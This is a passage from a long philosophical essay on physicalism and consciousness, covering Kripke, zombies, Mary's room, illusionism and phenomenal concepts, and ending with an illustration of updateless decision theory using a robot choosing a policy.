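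Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, considers several claims of identity, including the claim that one person's pain at a given moment was a particular brain event and the claim that pain in general is a type of brain event. His argument relies on rigid designators, which are expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation where they refer to anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid. "The inventor of bifocals" isn't, because someone else could have invented them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) list the expressions that Kripke counts as rigid, among them proper names, words for natural kinds such as "water", and words for sensations such as "pain". For pain in general, the argument runs as follows:

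1. "Pain" and "the firing of C-fibres" are both rigid.
2. If two rigid expressions refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible situation.
3. So if pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could exist without the other.
4. It seems that either could exist without the other.
5. An identity theorist must therefore explain why this appearance is misleading, or give up the identity.

It also seems that heat could have turned out not to be the motion of molecules. Kripke explains this by saying that we misdescribe what we are imagining. We imagine a situation in which something else produces the sensation of heat in us. That situation is possible, but what produces the sensation in it isn't heat.

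The same explanation doesn't work for pain. If we imagine that something other than C-fibre firing produces a feeling exactly like pain, we have imagined pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Joseph Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* describes this asymmetry as the centre of Kripke's case. His earlier paper, *Materialism and Qualia*, notes that a similar argument applies to functionalism, which identifies pain with a functional role rather than a kind of nerve activity. A computationalist who identifies seeing blue with running a certain program therefore faces the same demand for an explanation.

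*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* denies any asymmetry between heat and pain, pointing out that "heat" can mean a feeling as well as a physical quantity. The ambiguity is real, but Kripke can avoid it by using "heat" only for the physical quantity. He can then separate heat from the feeling it causes, which he can't do with pain.

Thomas Nagel offered a more promising reply in 1974, and Christopher Hill later developed it. When we imagine C-fibres firing, we picture what we would see through a microscope. To imagine pain, we put ourselves into a state a little like being in pain. We can do either kind of imagining without the other, so pain and C-fibre firing would seem separable even if they were identical. This gives Kripke the explanation he asked for and makes the appearance of contingency poor evidence against the identity, though it provides no evidence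 for it. Other physicalists give a similar explanation in terms of phenomenal concepts.

Kripke's own conclusion was cautious. Halpin (2009), in *Hard Problems, Interpretive Concepts, and Humean Laws*, points out that Kripke thought his argument counted against "the usual forms of materialism" but still described the mind-body problem as "wide open and extremely confusing".

### Do identities cost nothing?

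The identity theory lost most of its supporters in the decades after Smart's paper, but Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, notes that it has since gained several careful defenders. Some of them argue that identity is the best explanation of the correlations that neuroscientists find between brain states and experiences. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, examines how identities work in science and finds problems with this argument. Smart's remark about the burglar suggests one difficulty. If pain and C-fibre firing are one thing, there is no correlation between two things to explain. The claim that identities make a theory simpler avoids this difficulty, because it requires only that the theory have fewer laws.

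Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, tests that claim. He starts with Chalmers's remark that physicists look for laws simple enough to print on a T-shirt. Dualists need a longer list, because they have to add laws for pain, smell, colour and every other type of experience. A law for pain might be that a firing rate of R in certain brain areas produces pain of intensity f(R), where f is a simple function. If fundamental laws can mention only fundamental things, this law would have to describe those brain areas particle by particle, which would make it enormously long.

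Identity theorists avoid all of this. On their view, the rising firing rate is the rising pain, so f doesn't link two quantities. Pautz borrows Lewis's example of a picture made of a million black and white pixels. Some of the pixels form a smiling face, but no law of nature links the face to the pixels, because the face is just an arrangement of them. This holds even though nobody could write a definition of "face" that covered every arrangement of pixels that looks like one.

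Pautz argues that other forms of physicalism don't share this advantage. Jonathan Schaffer holds that experiences are distinct from brain states but that brain states ground them. Grounding is a kind of non-causal dependence, in which one fact holds because another does. Schaffer takes the link to be necessary, so he denies that zombies are possible. But he needs a principle linking firing rates to the intensities of pain they ground, and it looks just like the dualist's law with one verb changed. To show the similarity, Pautz replaces the two verbs with invented ones, so that brain states "bling" experiences for Chalmers and "zing" them for Schaffer.

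He adds a comparison with physics. Suppose that three laws determine how the universe changes, and a philosopher claims that the first state of the universe grounds all the later ones. She still needs three principles to say which later states it grounds, even if she calls those principles necessary or knowable by reason alone.

Chalmers objected in correspondence that truths we can know a priori (by reasoning without observation), such as "everything scarlet is red", never make a theory more complex. Pautz replies that this example adds no complexity because to be red is just to be scarlet or crimson or some other shade, so it is an instance of the logical rule that whatever is F is F or G. A principle linking brain states to something distinct from them goes beyond logic, even if we can know it a priori.

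Schaffer also argues from uniformity. Under physical laws, the state of the whole universe determines later states, whereas a dualist's laws would link one small region, a brain, to experiences at the same moment. Nothing else in fundamental physics works like that. Schaffer thinks grounding links between large things and small ones are found throughout nature, for instance between mountains and particles. Pautz answers that a few general principles could cover mountains, but none of them would mention experience, so brains would still need special principles of their own.

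Pautz's argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that any identity is true, and he is inclined to think that experiences are not brain states. One of his reasons is that if we start with red and keep moving to a quality almost exactly like the last, we will never arrive at a sound. But we could change the brain pattern for seeing red into the pattern for hearing a note by a series of tiny alterations. If colours were brain patterns, then, some series of tiny steps would lead from a colour to a sound. An identity theorist might reply that the patterns in between would be qualities that nobody has experienced, and that we can't be sure what those would be like.

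### The zombie argument

Many physicalists would like a stronger connection, in which someone who knew all the physical facts could work out the facts about experience. Chalmers's zombies are meant to show that this is impossible and that physicalism is false as a result. Let P be the complete physical truth about our world, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone sees blue. The argument then has four steps:

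1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false. We find no contradiction in this idea, however carefully we think about it.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible, meaning that there is a way things could have been in which P is true and Q is false.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts don't fix all the facts about experience.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The zombie argument requires only that zombies could have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that few people, if any, think zombies exist.

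Some physicalists reject the first step. They say we only think we can conceive of a zombie, because we don't imagine everything a complete copy of a brain would do. The experiments in *Zombie Intuitions* give this doubt some support. People's judgments about whether such a being is conceivable changed depending on whether researchers called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate". The word "zombie" seems to bring in associations from films, where zombies are visibly mindless. This weakens the evidence from quick reactions, though it matters less for philosophers who have thought about physical duplicates for years.

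Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Water, they point out, could not have been anything but H2O, although we seem able to conceive of its being something else. Chalmers replies, much as Kripke did about heat, that we are conceiving of a world in which a different liquid fills the lakes, and that world is possible. We can't redescribe a zombie world in this way, because we have specified that nothing in it feels like anything. Chalmers does allow one way out. Physics may describe only what matter does, in which case zombies might lack some hidden inner nature of matter that gives rise to experience. A physicalist who accepts this has to accept that matter is much stranger than most physicalists suppose.

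Halpin doubts the inference for a different reason. He describes a "Hume-world" in which every event happens as in ours but there are no laws of nature. Such a world seems conceivable, but if laws are just the best summary of events, as Lewis thought, a world with the same events must have the same laws, so a Hume-world is impossible. Halpin proposes that a zombie world is impossible for a similar reason, and that we have mistaken a change of perspective on one world for a difference between two worlds. The parallel won't persuade Chalmers, who thinks laws are also something over and above events. But anyone who accepts Lewis's account of laws already has a case where something seems conceivable and isn't possible.

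### Does reduction require deduction?

The disagreement about water led to a dispute over what a successful reduction requires. In the 1990s, Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued that a reasoner with enough information about our world could deduce a priori that water is H2O. The reasoner would learn from physics that H2O is the clear liquid in rain, rivers and baths, and would know from the meaning of "water" that water is whatever fits this description around here. If we can't deduce experience in the same way, experience is a special case.

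Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker replied in 1999 that we can't deduce facts about water in this way either. A complete microphysical description leaves open that the lakes might also contain a non-physical "ghost water" that plays the same part as H2O. Scientists identify water with H2O because this is the simplest theory, and they don't need a deduction. Once we have accepted an identity, it needs no further explanation. If historians find that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were always in the same place, discovering that they were one man explains why, and it makes little sense to go on asking why Twain was Clemens. Block and Stalnaker conclude that the lack of a deduction from physics to experience doesn't count against physicalism.

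In their 2001 reply, Chalmers and Jackson deal with ghost water by adding to the description a statement that it leaves nothing out. They also deny that the deduction requires a definition of water. People can judge whether someone in a story knows something or has only made a lucky guess, although philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge. With a full enough description, people can likewise judge what is water. If simplicity is what favours H2O, a reasoner who has all the facts can weigh simplicity without new observations.

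Chalmers and Jackson's full description includes facts about experience as well as physics, because they don't think the facts about experience follow from the rest of the description. It also states who and where the reasoner is, because "water" refers to the liquid in the reasoner's own surroundings. So even the deduction about water requires a pointer.

The reply is strong on ghost water but weaker as an argument for bridge laws. Chalmers has said that an identity we can't deduce, even from all the other facts, would be as basic as a fundamental law. Pautz's distinction suggests otherwise, because he measures a theory's complexity by how complex the world would be if the theory were true, not by how anyone could come to know it. If seeing blue is a brain process, they are one thing, whether or not any reasoner could deduce this. Physicalists can therefore give up on a deduction and still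 do without bridge laws, but only if they accept an identity. If they hold instead that the experience is distinct from the brain process but follows necessarily from it, they still need Schaffer's principles.

### Zombies who write books

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different objection to the zombie argument in his blog post *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). A zombie world contains a copy of Chalmers who writes *The Conscious Mind*, including every argument for the hard problem, but is wrong about his own inner life. The physical causes of the book are the same in both worlds. If those causes are sufficient, as Chalmers accepts, then experience had no part in producing the book in our world either. Yudkowsky finds it incredible that a process unaffected by experience should happen to produce a true book about it. Such a process would be like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees,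 which gives the right reading but shouldn't be trusted.

Chalmers had already discussed the problem at length in the book, where he called it the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He denies that we know our own experience through a causal chain like the one that connects a thermometer to a room. On his view, just having an experience gives a person evidence that the zombie lacks. He adds that the experience is part of the person's belief, so the zombie doesn't have the same belief.

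This may explain how Chalmers can be justified in believing that he is conscious, but it doesn't explain why the physical process should produce true sentences, which is the coincidence that bothers Yudkowsky. Chalmers can say that the psychophysical laws connect experience to the processes that produce such reports. But then nothing explains why the laws fit the reports so neatly.

The objection doesn't apply to dualists who think that experience affects neurons. They can say that experience caused the book, though physics would then be incomplete and a physical duplicate without experience would probably behave differently. The objection also doesn't show how experience follows from physics, though Yudkowsky expects that it does, in some way people don't yet understand. Simplicity alone can't settle the matter, even though one basic kind of thing is simpler than two. The same argument would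 imply that gravity must somehow produce quarks.

### Denying the experience

Yudkowsky takes consciousness to be whatever makes people talk about it. Illusionists agree that something in the brain produces the talk, but they think this cause is nothing like what people describe. Smart had earlier found a related view in Wittgenstein attractive. On that view, a man who says that he has an orange after-image is giving in to a temptation to say that there is an orange patch on the wall, and isn't reporting anything. Smart rejected this view because he thought that people who describe their sensations are making genuine reports.

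Keith Frankish defends a more developed version in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He accepts that people see, feel pain and report on their own states, but denies that these states have phenomenal properties, the private and indescribable qualities that seem to make up what an experience is like. According to Frankish, introspection represents complex physical states in a simplified way that makes them seem to have such qualities. He calls the physical properties that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal "quasi-phenomenal".

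Frankish illustrates this with a wooden object, described by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, that looks from one angle like an impossible solid triangle. To explain it, we need to know the real shape of the wood and why it looks impossible from that angle, but we don't need new geometry. Frankish wants to replace the hard problem with a similar question, which he calls the illusion problem. For the person under the sky, an illusionist would explain how light affects the visual cortex, how another system in the brain monitors the result, and why that system represents it as having an indescribable blueness. Every step would be a physical cause with a physical effect. The explanation would need no law connecting brain states to blueness, since there would be no blueness for the law to produce.

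A good explanation of this kind would also undermine the zombie argument. Zombies would have the same introspective systems as we do and would be under the same illusion, so we would also lack the "further" thing they are supposed to lack.

Chalmers writes that he has little idea what it could mean to call consciousness an illusion. When he is absorbed in an orange sensation, he says, "something is going on", and it needs explaining. The philosopher John Searle put a similar objection more sharply. We can usually distinguish how things appear from how they are. For example, a straight stick can look bent in water. But if it seems to me that I am in pain, that seeming is already an experience, and the illusionist still has to explain it.

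Frankish replies that the critic assumes there is only one kind of seeming. In his sense, for something to seem blue is for the brain to represent it as blue, and a representation need not have the quality it represents. A map can show a mountain without being steep, and an introspective system can represent a state as having phenomenal blueness without producing any. A critic who insists that such representation leaves out the real appearance is assuming that phenomenal properties exist, which is the point in dispute.

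This clears illusionism of contradiction, but illusionists still have a lot to explain. When two equal lines look unequal because of the arrows at their ends, people easily accept that the difference is only apparent, even though they still see it. Most people can't make the same kind of sense of the idea that their pain only seems to hurt. François Kammerer argues that illusionists must explain why this illusion is so much harder to accept than others. No one has yet given a full account of how the brain would create the illusion, so the explanation that is supposed to replace the bridge is still mostly missing.

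In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers encourages people to work on that explanation. He argues that everyone should want to know why people say consciousness is puzzling, since saying so is behaviour and should have a physical explanation. He doesn't expect the answer to show that consciousness is an illusion. But if brains would produce these reports whatever the truth about experience, the reports would be much weaker evidence for bridge laws, and Chalmers would have to rely entirely on his claim that we know our own experience directly.

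### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked philosophers about these questions in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. The percentages below are the share of those answering each question who accepted or leaned towards a view. About 1,600 answered the question on zombies and about 1,000 the question on consciousness. Some chose more than one answer.

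| Question | Answer | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies | Inconceivable | 16.4 |
| | Conceivable but not possible | 36.5 |
| | Metaphysically possible | 24.4 |
| | Other | 22.5 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism | 33.0 |
| | Dualism | 22.0 |
| | Identity theory | 13.3 |
| | Panpsychism (mind is present throughout nature) | 7.5 |
| | Eliminativism | 4.5 |
| | Other | 22.7 |

The most popular view of zombies accepts the first step of Chalmers's argument and rejects the second. Eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism, has few supporters. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and participants could skip questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

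In the same survey, 62.4 per cent said there is a hard problem of consciousness, while 51.9 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so unless very different people answered the two questions, some physicalists believe in the hard problem. They presumably think experience is hard to explain physically but no extra law of nature produces it. Opinions also changed little among philosophers who took part in both 2009 and 2020. The view that zombies are possible gained only about three points relative to the other answers, and this was one of the ten largest shifts Bourget and Chalmers found in that group.

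## Whether self-reference can replace a bridge law

Physicalists who find experience hard to explain but deny that nature contains bridge laws have to say where the difficulty comes from. Many look for its source in the way people think about their own minds. A person can refer to one of her states by describing it or by attending to it while she is in it. If no description supplies the second kind of reference, even a complete physics could seem to leave experience out.

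For someone looking at a blue sky, the argument goes like this:

1. She is in a certain brain state, B.
2. She can refer to B by description, as a neuroscientist would, or from the inside as "this", by attending to what she is undergoing.
3. No description of B, however detailed, gives anyone the inside way of referring to it.
4. So nobody can deduce "B is this" from a physical description, even if B and this are one state.
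5. The failure of the deduction is therefore no evidence that there are two states, or that nature needs a law to link them.

R1 couldn't learn from its floor plan alone which entry it was, and step 3 extends this point to experience. But the argument doesn't prove that "B" and "this" refer to one state. Its supporters usually accept the identity for other reasons, such as simplicity, and use the argument to explain why it is so hard to believe. If they are wrong about the identity, "B" and "this" refer to two things, and we again have to ask whether a bridge law connects them.

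### Mary and the lost traveller

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, defends an argument he had published four years earlier. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including what every brain state causes. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thinks she obviously learns what it is like to see red. If so, her earlier knowledge was incomplete even though it included every physical fact, and he concludes that physicalism is false.

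Mary had never seen red while she was in the room, so there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. Jackson's objection to physicalism is that when she leaves, she also learns something about other people, who had been seeing red all along.

Perry (2001), in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, asks whether someone who already accepts physicalism should give it up because of Mary, zombies or Kripke's argument. His reply about Mary draws on his work on the shopper with the torn sack. A traveller who has memorised a city map and then gets lost learns something useful when she realises "I am in Market Square", although the map already showed every street. Perry distinguishes two kinds of content in her thought. Its subject-matter content is about her and the square. Its reflexive content is a condition on the thought itself, which is true only if whoever is thinking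 that very thought is in the square.

B now stands for the state people are in when they see red. In her room, Mary already knew that people are in B when they see red. Outside, she thinks, "This is the state people are in when they see red." If the state she means is B, the two thoughts have the same subject matter. But the new thought, unlike the old one, is true only if the state she is attending to as she thinks it is the one other people are in when they see red. So she has gained knowledge, and her books left out no fact about the world.

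Perry's distinction explains how someone can learn something without discovering a new object or property, but Mary's case may not be like the traveller's. A friend can phone the traveller and tell her that she is in Market Square, just as an engineer can tell R1 which entry to tag. No such message would tell Mary what red looks like, even if she knew who she was, what time it was and which room she was in, and a scanner had predicted that her brain would enter B at noon the next day.

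Someone who watches the traveller on a security camera can know exactly what she is about to find out, though he would express it as "She is in Market Square". However, if a colleague of Mary's who has never left his own black-and-white room follows her release on a monitor, he can know which state her brain enters, and when, but he doesn't seem to know what she has learned.

Perry could answer that the phone call works only because the traveller is already standing somewhere. She has a "here" to connect to the map, whereas Mary has no "this" until her brain is in B. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin described a case that separates getting a "this" from connecting it to what one already knows. Her Mary-like character enters a room decorated with patches of colour before seeing any familiar object. She now has experiences to attend to but can't tell which of them other people have when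 they look at the sky. Telling her "that patch is blue" settles the matter, just as the phone call does for the traveller. Perry's comparison therefore fits the step of connecting a "this" but not the step of getting one, because no phone call could have given it to her.

Some physicalists deny that Mary learns any fact when she gets her "this". David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains abilities, such as being able to recognise, remember and imagine red. Similarly, a book can't teach someone to ride a bicycle, even if it leaves out no facts about bicycles. Brian Loar objected that Mary can also reason with what she has learned. She can think, "If this is what red is like for other people, my theory of colour vision was right," and she could be wrong about the part after "if". Abilities aren't true or false, so she must gain more than abilities.

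Jackson later became a physicalist. He came to think that experiences represent the world as being a certain way, and that Mary enters a new kind of representational state without encountering a new property. A review of the collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists him with Nemirow and Daniel Dennett among the physicalists who reply to his original argument. In the same collection, Torin Alter argues that Jackson's new answer fails. Jackson's change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reminder that the intuition about Mary is only as reliable as our grasp of what knowing every physical fact would be like.

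### Using an experience to refer to itself

Loar had his own explanation of how Mary gets her "this". Someone who notices an unfamiliar plant while walking through a desert may soon be able to pick out others of "that kind" without a name or description for it. Loar called this kind of concept recognitional, and thought that phenomenal concepts were recognitional concepts for a person's own states. The walker recognises the plant by its appearance, which is distinct from the plant, but according to Loar, a person doesn't recognise her own experience by anything distinct from it, so her concept refers to it directly. This is also his answer to Max Black's objection to the identity theory.

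In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. The sentence "The word 'blue' has four letters" contains the word it is about. On his account, a phenomenal concept has a frame, "the experience: …", which a person fills with the experience itself or with a copy she produces by imagining it. Mary has nothing to put in the frame until she has seen red. If she could use her knowledge of the brain to stimulate her own visual cortex, she could acquire the concept without leaving the room, which suggests that she lacks the state, not information about it.

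Papineau uses this account to explain why people so strongly feel that experience can't be physical. When someone thinks about red phenomenally, her thought contains something like an experience of red. When she thinks about neurons firing, it doesn't. She notices that the second thought leaves out the experience, and wrongly concludes that neurons firing must leave it out too. But a thought can be about a toothache without hurting. In a reply to Chalmers's work on why people find consciousness puzzling, Papineau quotes his claim that "we need an explanatory bridge" from the brain's functions to experience. Papineau thinks the two are the same thing, so no bridge is needed.

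Closer To Truth's *Ismael's Reflexive Representation and Situated Self* summarises a related account by the philosopher Jenann Ismael. A mind can use one of its own states as a sample in a thought such as "this experience is such-and-such a neural state", without having to describe the state from outside. This would help explain why a person seems to know her present experience without inferring it, and why nobody else can get the same access by collecting more descriptions.

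On all these accounts, phenomenal concepts are isolated, meaning that no chain of reasoning leads to them from physical concepts. As Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet explain in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical information a person has, she can still think that it might all be true while "this" was different or missing. We should therefore expect people to find zombies conceivable even if physicalism is true.

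Joseph Levine doubted that pointing could explain so much, because people can point at things they know nothing about. "Whatever is in this box" refers to the contents of the box without revealing them. After her release, Mary seems to know more than that about red, for instance that it is more like orange than like blue. Papineau's account explains this better than bare pointing does, because the thought contains the state itself, along with its similarities to other states. He compares such thoughts to quotation, but a quoted word is on display because a reader can see the page. Papineau still has to explain why anything should be on display to a person merely because one of her brain states is part of her thought.

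### What a physicist needs from the mind

Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, asks how much of this dispute physics has to resolve. Physics can't ignore observers, since scientists test every theory by what someone observes. In quantum mechanics, the equation that governs how physical systems change implies, taken alone, that a person who measures a particle in a combination of states will end up in a combination of states in which she sees different results. But she always sees only one result. To address this conflict, a physicist needs some account of what happens in the person.

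Ismael thinks it is enough to have a functional account of how information reaches a person, how the brain uses it and how the person moves as a result. Physicists can look for the brain processes that go with experience and leave open whether the two are connected by meaning, by metaphysical necessity or by a special psychophysical law. She defends physics with Chalmers's own argument, which separates consciousness so completely from everything the brain does that nothing in physics could depend on it. If consciousness did affect how matter moves, physicists could detect the effect and would then treat consciousness as physical.

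This argument is convincing for a theory that predicts what an observer will report. Such a theory needs a pointer to the observer and a reader program for what her brain registers, and both can be specified in functional terms. Ismael doesn't offer the argument as a solution to the hard problem. She writes that she doesn't think anybody has a satisfying answer to Chalmers's arguments, and that there may not be one in the terms their supporters demand.

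### Would a zombie have the same concepts?

Chalmers directs his main objection at every version of the phenomenal-concept approach. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2007), he says its supporters offer the next best thing to a physical explanation of consciousness, which is a physical explanation of why we find a gap. Let P be the complete physical truth and C the claim that people have concepts with whatever special feature the physicalist proposes, such as Papineau's frame with an experience in it. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of P being true and C false.

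- If we can, physics doesn't explain C any better than it explains experience. The physicalist has a new gap, between the brain and its phenomenal concepts.
- If we can't, zombies have these concepts as well. But when a zombie Mary leaves her room, she doesn't find out what red is like, because for her it isn't like anything. She has C without our knowledge, so C can't be what explains our knowledge.

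Suppose engineers give R1 the kind of memory Papineau describes. It stores a camera reading inside a frame, and R1's program can compare stored readings but can't access the circuits that hold them. If the engineers then load a full circuit diagram, the program won't be able to derive "this reading" from it. The program might print a message saying so, perhaps adding that the diagram leaves something out. The engineers could explain the whole message without asking whether R1 feels anything. A concept that physics can explain this easily falls under the dilemma's second case, and Chalmers would say that it explains the message but not what Mary knows.

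Many physicalists answer the first case by saying that the gap isn't new. The thought "I have a concept that contains this experience" uses a phenomenal concept to describe a phenomenal concept, so nobody can deduce it from physics, as the approach predicts. If we describe the same concept in functional terms, as the engineers would, we can deduce from physics that the thinker has it.

The second case concerns what a zombie knows. Carruthers and Veillet reply that a zombie's word "experience" would refer to the physical state that causes the zombie to use the word. A zombie Mary would then gain a true and well-founded belief about that state, much as Mary does about hers. The philosopher Katalin Balog had used a similar idea against the zombie argument. A zombie in a purely physical world could repeat the argument word for word, and its conclusion would be false. If the zombie's premises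 are true of its own states, the argument can't be valid.

Chalmers finds it more plausible that the zombie's premises are false. He imagines a zombie Chalmers who insists, against a zombie Dennett, that experience has qualities of the kind Mary discovers. On Balog's reading, zombie Chalmers is right, but Chalmers says that in that world, at least, zombie Dennett should surely win. Most people probably share this reaction. A physicalist can explain it by pointing out that the zombies are stipulated to have no experience in our sense of the word, and that we judge their debate by our sense rather than theirs.

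Murillo-Lara objects to the second case on different grounds, arguing that zombies can't be in our position with regard to consciousness because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. A zombie might have the right concepts but nothing of the right kind to apply them to. So if a creature needs all our psychological attributes to share our position, a zombie's failure to share it doesn't show that phenomenal concepts explain nothing.

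This is a fair objection to the dilemma, but it makes the explanation of Mary's knowledge depend partly on her state being an experience. The concept explains how she refers to the state, and the identity has to explain the rest. Physicalists who already accept an identity can accept this. But some had hoped to explain Mary's discovery in purely physical terms that would persuade someone who doubted the identity, and Chalmers's dilemma makes this seem unattainable.

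### Pointing without feeling

Richard Brown's theory of consciousness provides another test, because it separates pointing from feeling by design. According to Renero and Brown (2022), in *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness*, being in a conscious state with a certain character just is having an appropriate higher-order representation of oneself as being in a state with that character. "Appropriate" means that the representation seems to arise spontaneously, without inference, and represents the subject as being in the state now. When someone consciously sees the sky, her brain represents her as seeing blue, and what it is like for her depends entirely on the content of that representation.

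Brown's later book, *Consciousness as representing one's mind* (2025), develops the distinction between pointer content and descriptive content. According to *Indexical Unity*, he compares the pointer to the address behind a web link, which determines which page opens but doesn't appear on the screen. If the pointer targets a state of seeing crimson but the descriptive content is only "red", the person experiences a generic red. Brown calls a creature that has only pointers "a zombie or super-blindsight type case". People with blindsight can guess correctly about objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, and a person with super-blindsight would do this without prompting.

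If Brown is right, referring to a state from the inside isn't enough for experience, and it may not even be enough for the sense that an experience is one's own. In a 2015 paper quoted in Closer To Truth's *Brown's "HOROR" Higher-Order Representationalism*, he says that an experience seems to be *for me* because I represent myself as being in the state. *Indexical Unity* reports that this too requires content that shows up in experience, the mental counterpart of the word "I". A ghost pointer, which only marks an entry, could work in a creature with no feeling of being anyone.

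The theory also allows the reverse case, in which the higher-order description is present and its target is missing, but the person still has the experience. The pointer can therefore refer to nothing without changing what the experience is like for her. Ned Block considers this a serious problem for higher-order theories in general, because they began from the idea that a conscious state is one a person is aware of being in, and in this case there is an experience but no such state.

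Physicalists can resist Brown's conclusion in at least two ways. Some think that seeing blue is already conscious before the person represents herself as seeing it. On that view, a creature with a bare pointer might have plenty of experience but be unable to say much about it. Papineau and Ismael can add that the concepts they describe contain the experience, so these concepts can't be empty in the way that an address can. Both replies take the felt state for granted and explain how a person thinks about it, so they give up on using the pointer to explain why the state feels like anything.

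Brown's own theory also relies on a connecting principle. It specifies which brain states are conscious and how their content fixes what the experience is like, so it supplies both a selection law and a decoding law. Brown treats the connection as an identity and the theory as an empirical conjecture. Jonathan Farrell argues in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* that theories of this kind fail at their first step, explaining consciousness in terms of representation. Even if Farrell is wrong, the principle linking the representation to the feeling is a claim about descriptive content and doesn't involve the pointer.

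### Does a physical description need a standpoint?

All of these arguments start with a complete physical description and address whether reference from a standpoint adds anything to it. In her post *puzzles for physicalists*, Jessica Taylor instead says she thinks that physical descriptions already depend on such reference.

Taylor argues that references which look impersonal work only because someone uses them from a particular place. People usually treat "my phone" as shorthand for an impersonal reference like "the phone at these coordinates", but Taylor points out that a large enough universe may contain a twin Earth with a phone at the same coordinates. A longer address could tell the two planets apart, but its length in bits would grow with the size of the universe, and nobody uses such addresses. Similarly, a computer can reach its own files, even offline, through an address that always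 means "this machine", so it would be pointless to send the request around the world to a globally unique address.

She applies this to physics. If "the physical world" means whatever causes our experimental results, those results are the ones that reach us. Likewise, R1's floor plan would fit an identical warehouse in another city equally well, but it is a plan of R1's warehouse because the cameras that produced it hang from R1's ceiling. On this view, a map needs a pointer to be a map of a particular place, as well as to mark a position on it.

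Taylor also thinks that physicalists can't justify physics without observers. We believe physics because it predicts what people observe, so a physicalist has to say which physical events count as observations. If she uses physics to conclude that they are the events in a certain region of the brain, she is relying on the theory whose evidence she was asked to identify.

A commenter on the post objected that Taylor had shown only that reference depends on a standpoint, which is a point about language and doesn't imply that the things people refer to depend on one. Another imagined watching intelligent creatures in the Game of Life. Some of them would decide that pointing must be a basic feature of reality, but an outsider could see that cells switching on and off explained everything they did. Taylor replied that the outsider first has to decide which patterns count as creatures or as pointing,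 using concepts learned from the outsider's own case.

The commenters seem right about what exists. Taylor expects that a neutral map of both worlds would treat nobody as special, and she doesn't claim that physicalism is false. Her argument is stronger as a point about method. A theorist who claims to deduce everything from a description with no standpoint has usually relied on a standpoint to specify what the description is about. This helps explain why nobody can derive "I am here" from physics, because people have to know roughly where they are before they can use a physical description. It doesn't help explain Mary's case, because she had a standpoint throughout her years in the room.

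### Why this state feels like blue

The ghost pointer explains well why "me" is missing from the map. Once R1's tag is on the right entry, R1 has no further fact about the warehouse to find. Nobody has proposed a law of nature that makes R1 the robot it is, though Thomas Nagel thought it remained strange that one of the world's many people should be *me*.

In the case of blue, however, two theories with the same physics and the same pointer can have different reader programs. Given the brain state of the person under the sky, one program could return blue and the other yellow, so something other than the pointer has to determine which is correct.

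A physicalist would say that the person can choose. She attends to her experience while a scanner shows her what her brain is doing, and she concludes that the experience is the brain activity. Repeating this for every colour and sound would give her a long list of pairs. Papineau would read each pair as one state under two names, while Chalmers would read the list as evidence for laws. The way she compiled the list doesn't favour either reading, so the case for an identity has to come from elsewhere, such as Pautz's point that identities need fewer laws.

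The list also covers only her own states, because she can't attend from the inside to the states of a bat or a robot. Papineau accepts that, as a result, our phenomenal concepts are too vague to settle whether creatures built very differently from us share our experiences, and that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter. Self-reference won't satisfy anyone who thinks there is always a fact and that a theory should specify it.

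## Designs for reasoners without separate bridge hypotheses

Four proposals try to avoid bridge hypotheses, including updateless decision theory, which Bensinger named as a possible exception to his case for them. In each, another part of the design has to connect a machine's data to what the machine expects or does, as a bridge hypothesis would.

### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every input the agent might receive. It chooses once, using a weight for each world it considers, and never changes those weights in response to what it sees.

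Suppose R1 considers three worlds and gains 1 point in any world where it reaches the charger:

| World | Weight | Wall ahead | Input to R1's program | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Red | "red" | Left |
| 2 | 0.2 | Red | "blue" (crossed wires) | Left |
| 3 | 0.5 | Blue | "blue" | Right |

With two inputs and two possible turns, there are four policies. Always turning left scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and always turning right also scores 0.5. Turning left on "red" and right on "blue" scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while the opposite policy scores 0.2. R1 adopts the policy that scores 0.8. When "blue" arrives, it turns right without working out which world it is in. Cai would have needed a bridge hypothesis about the crossed wires, but R1 treats them as just part of World 2.

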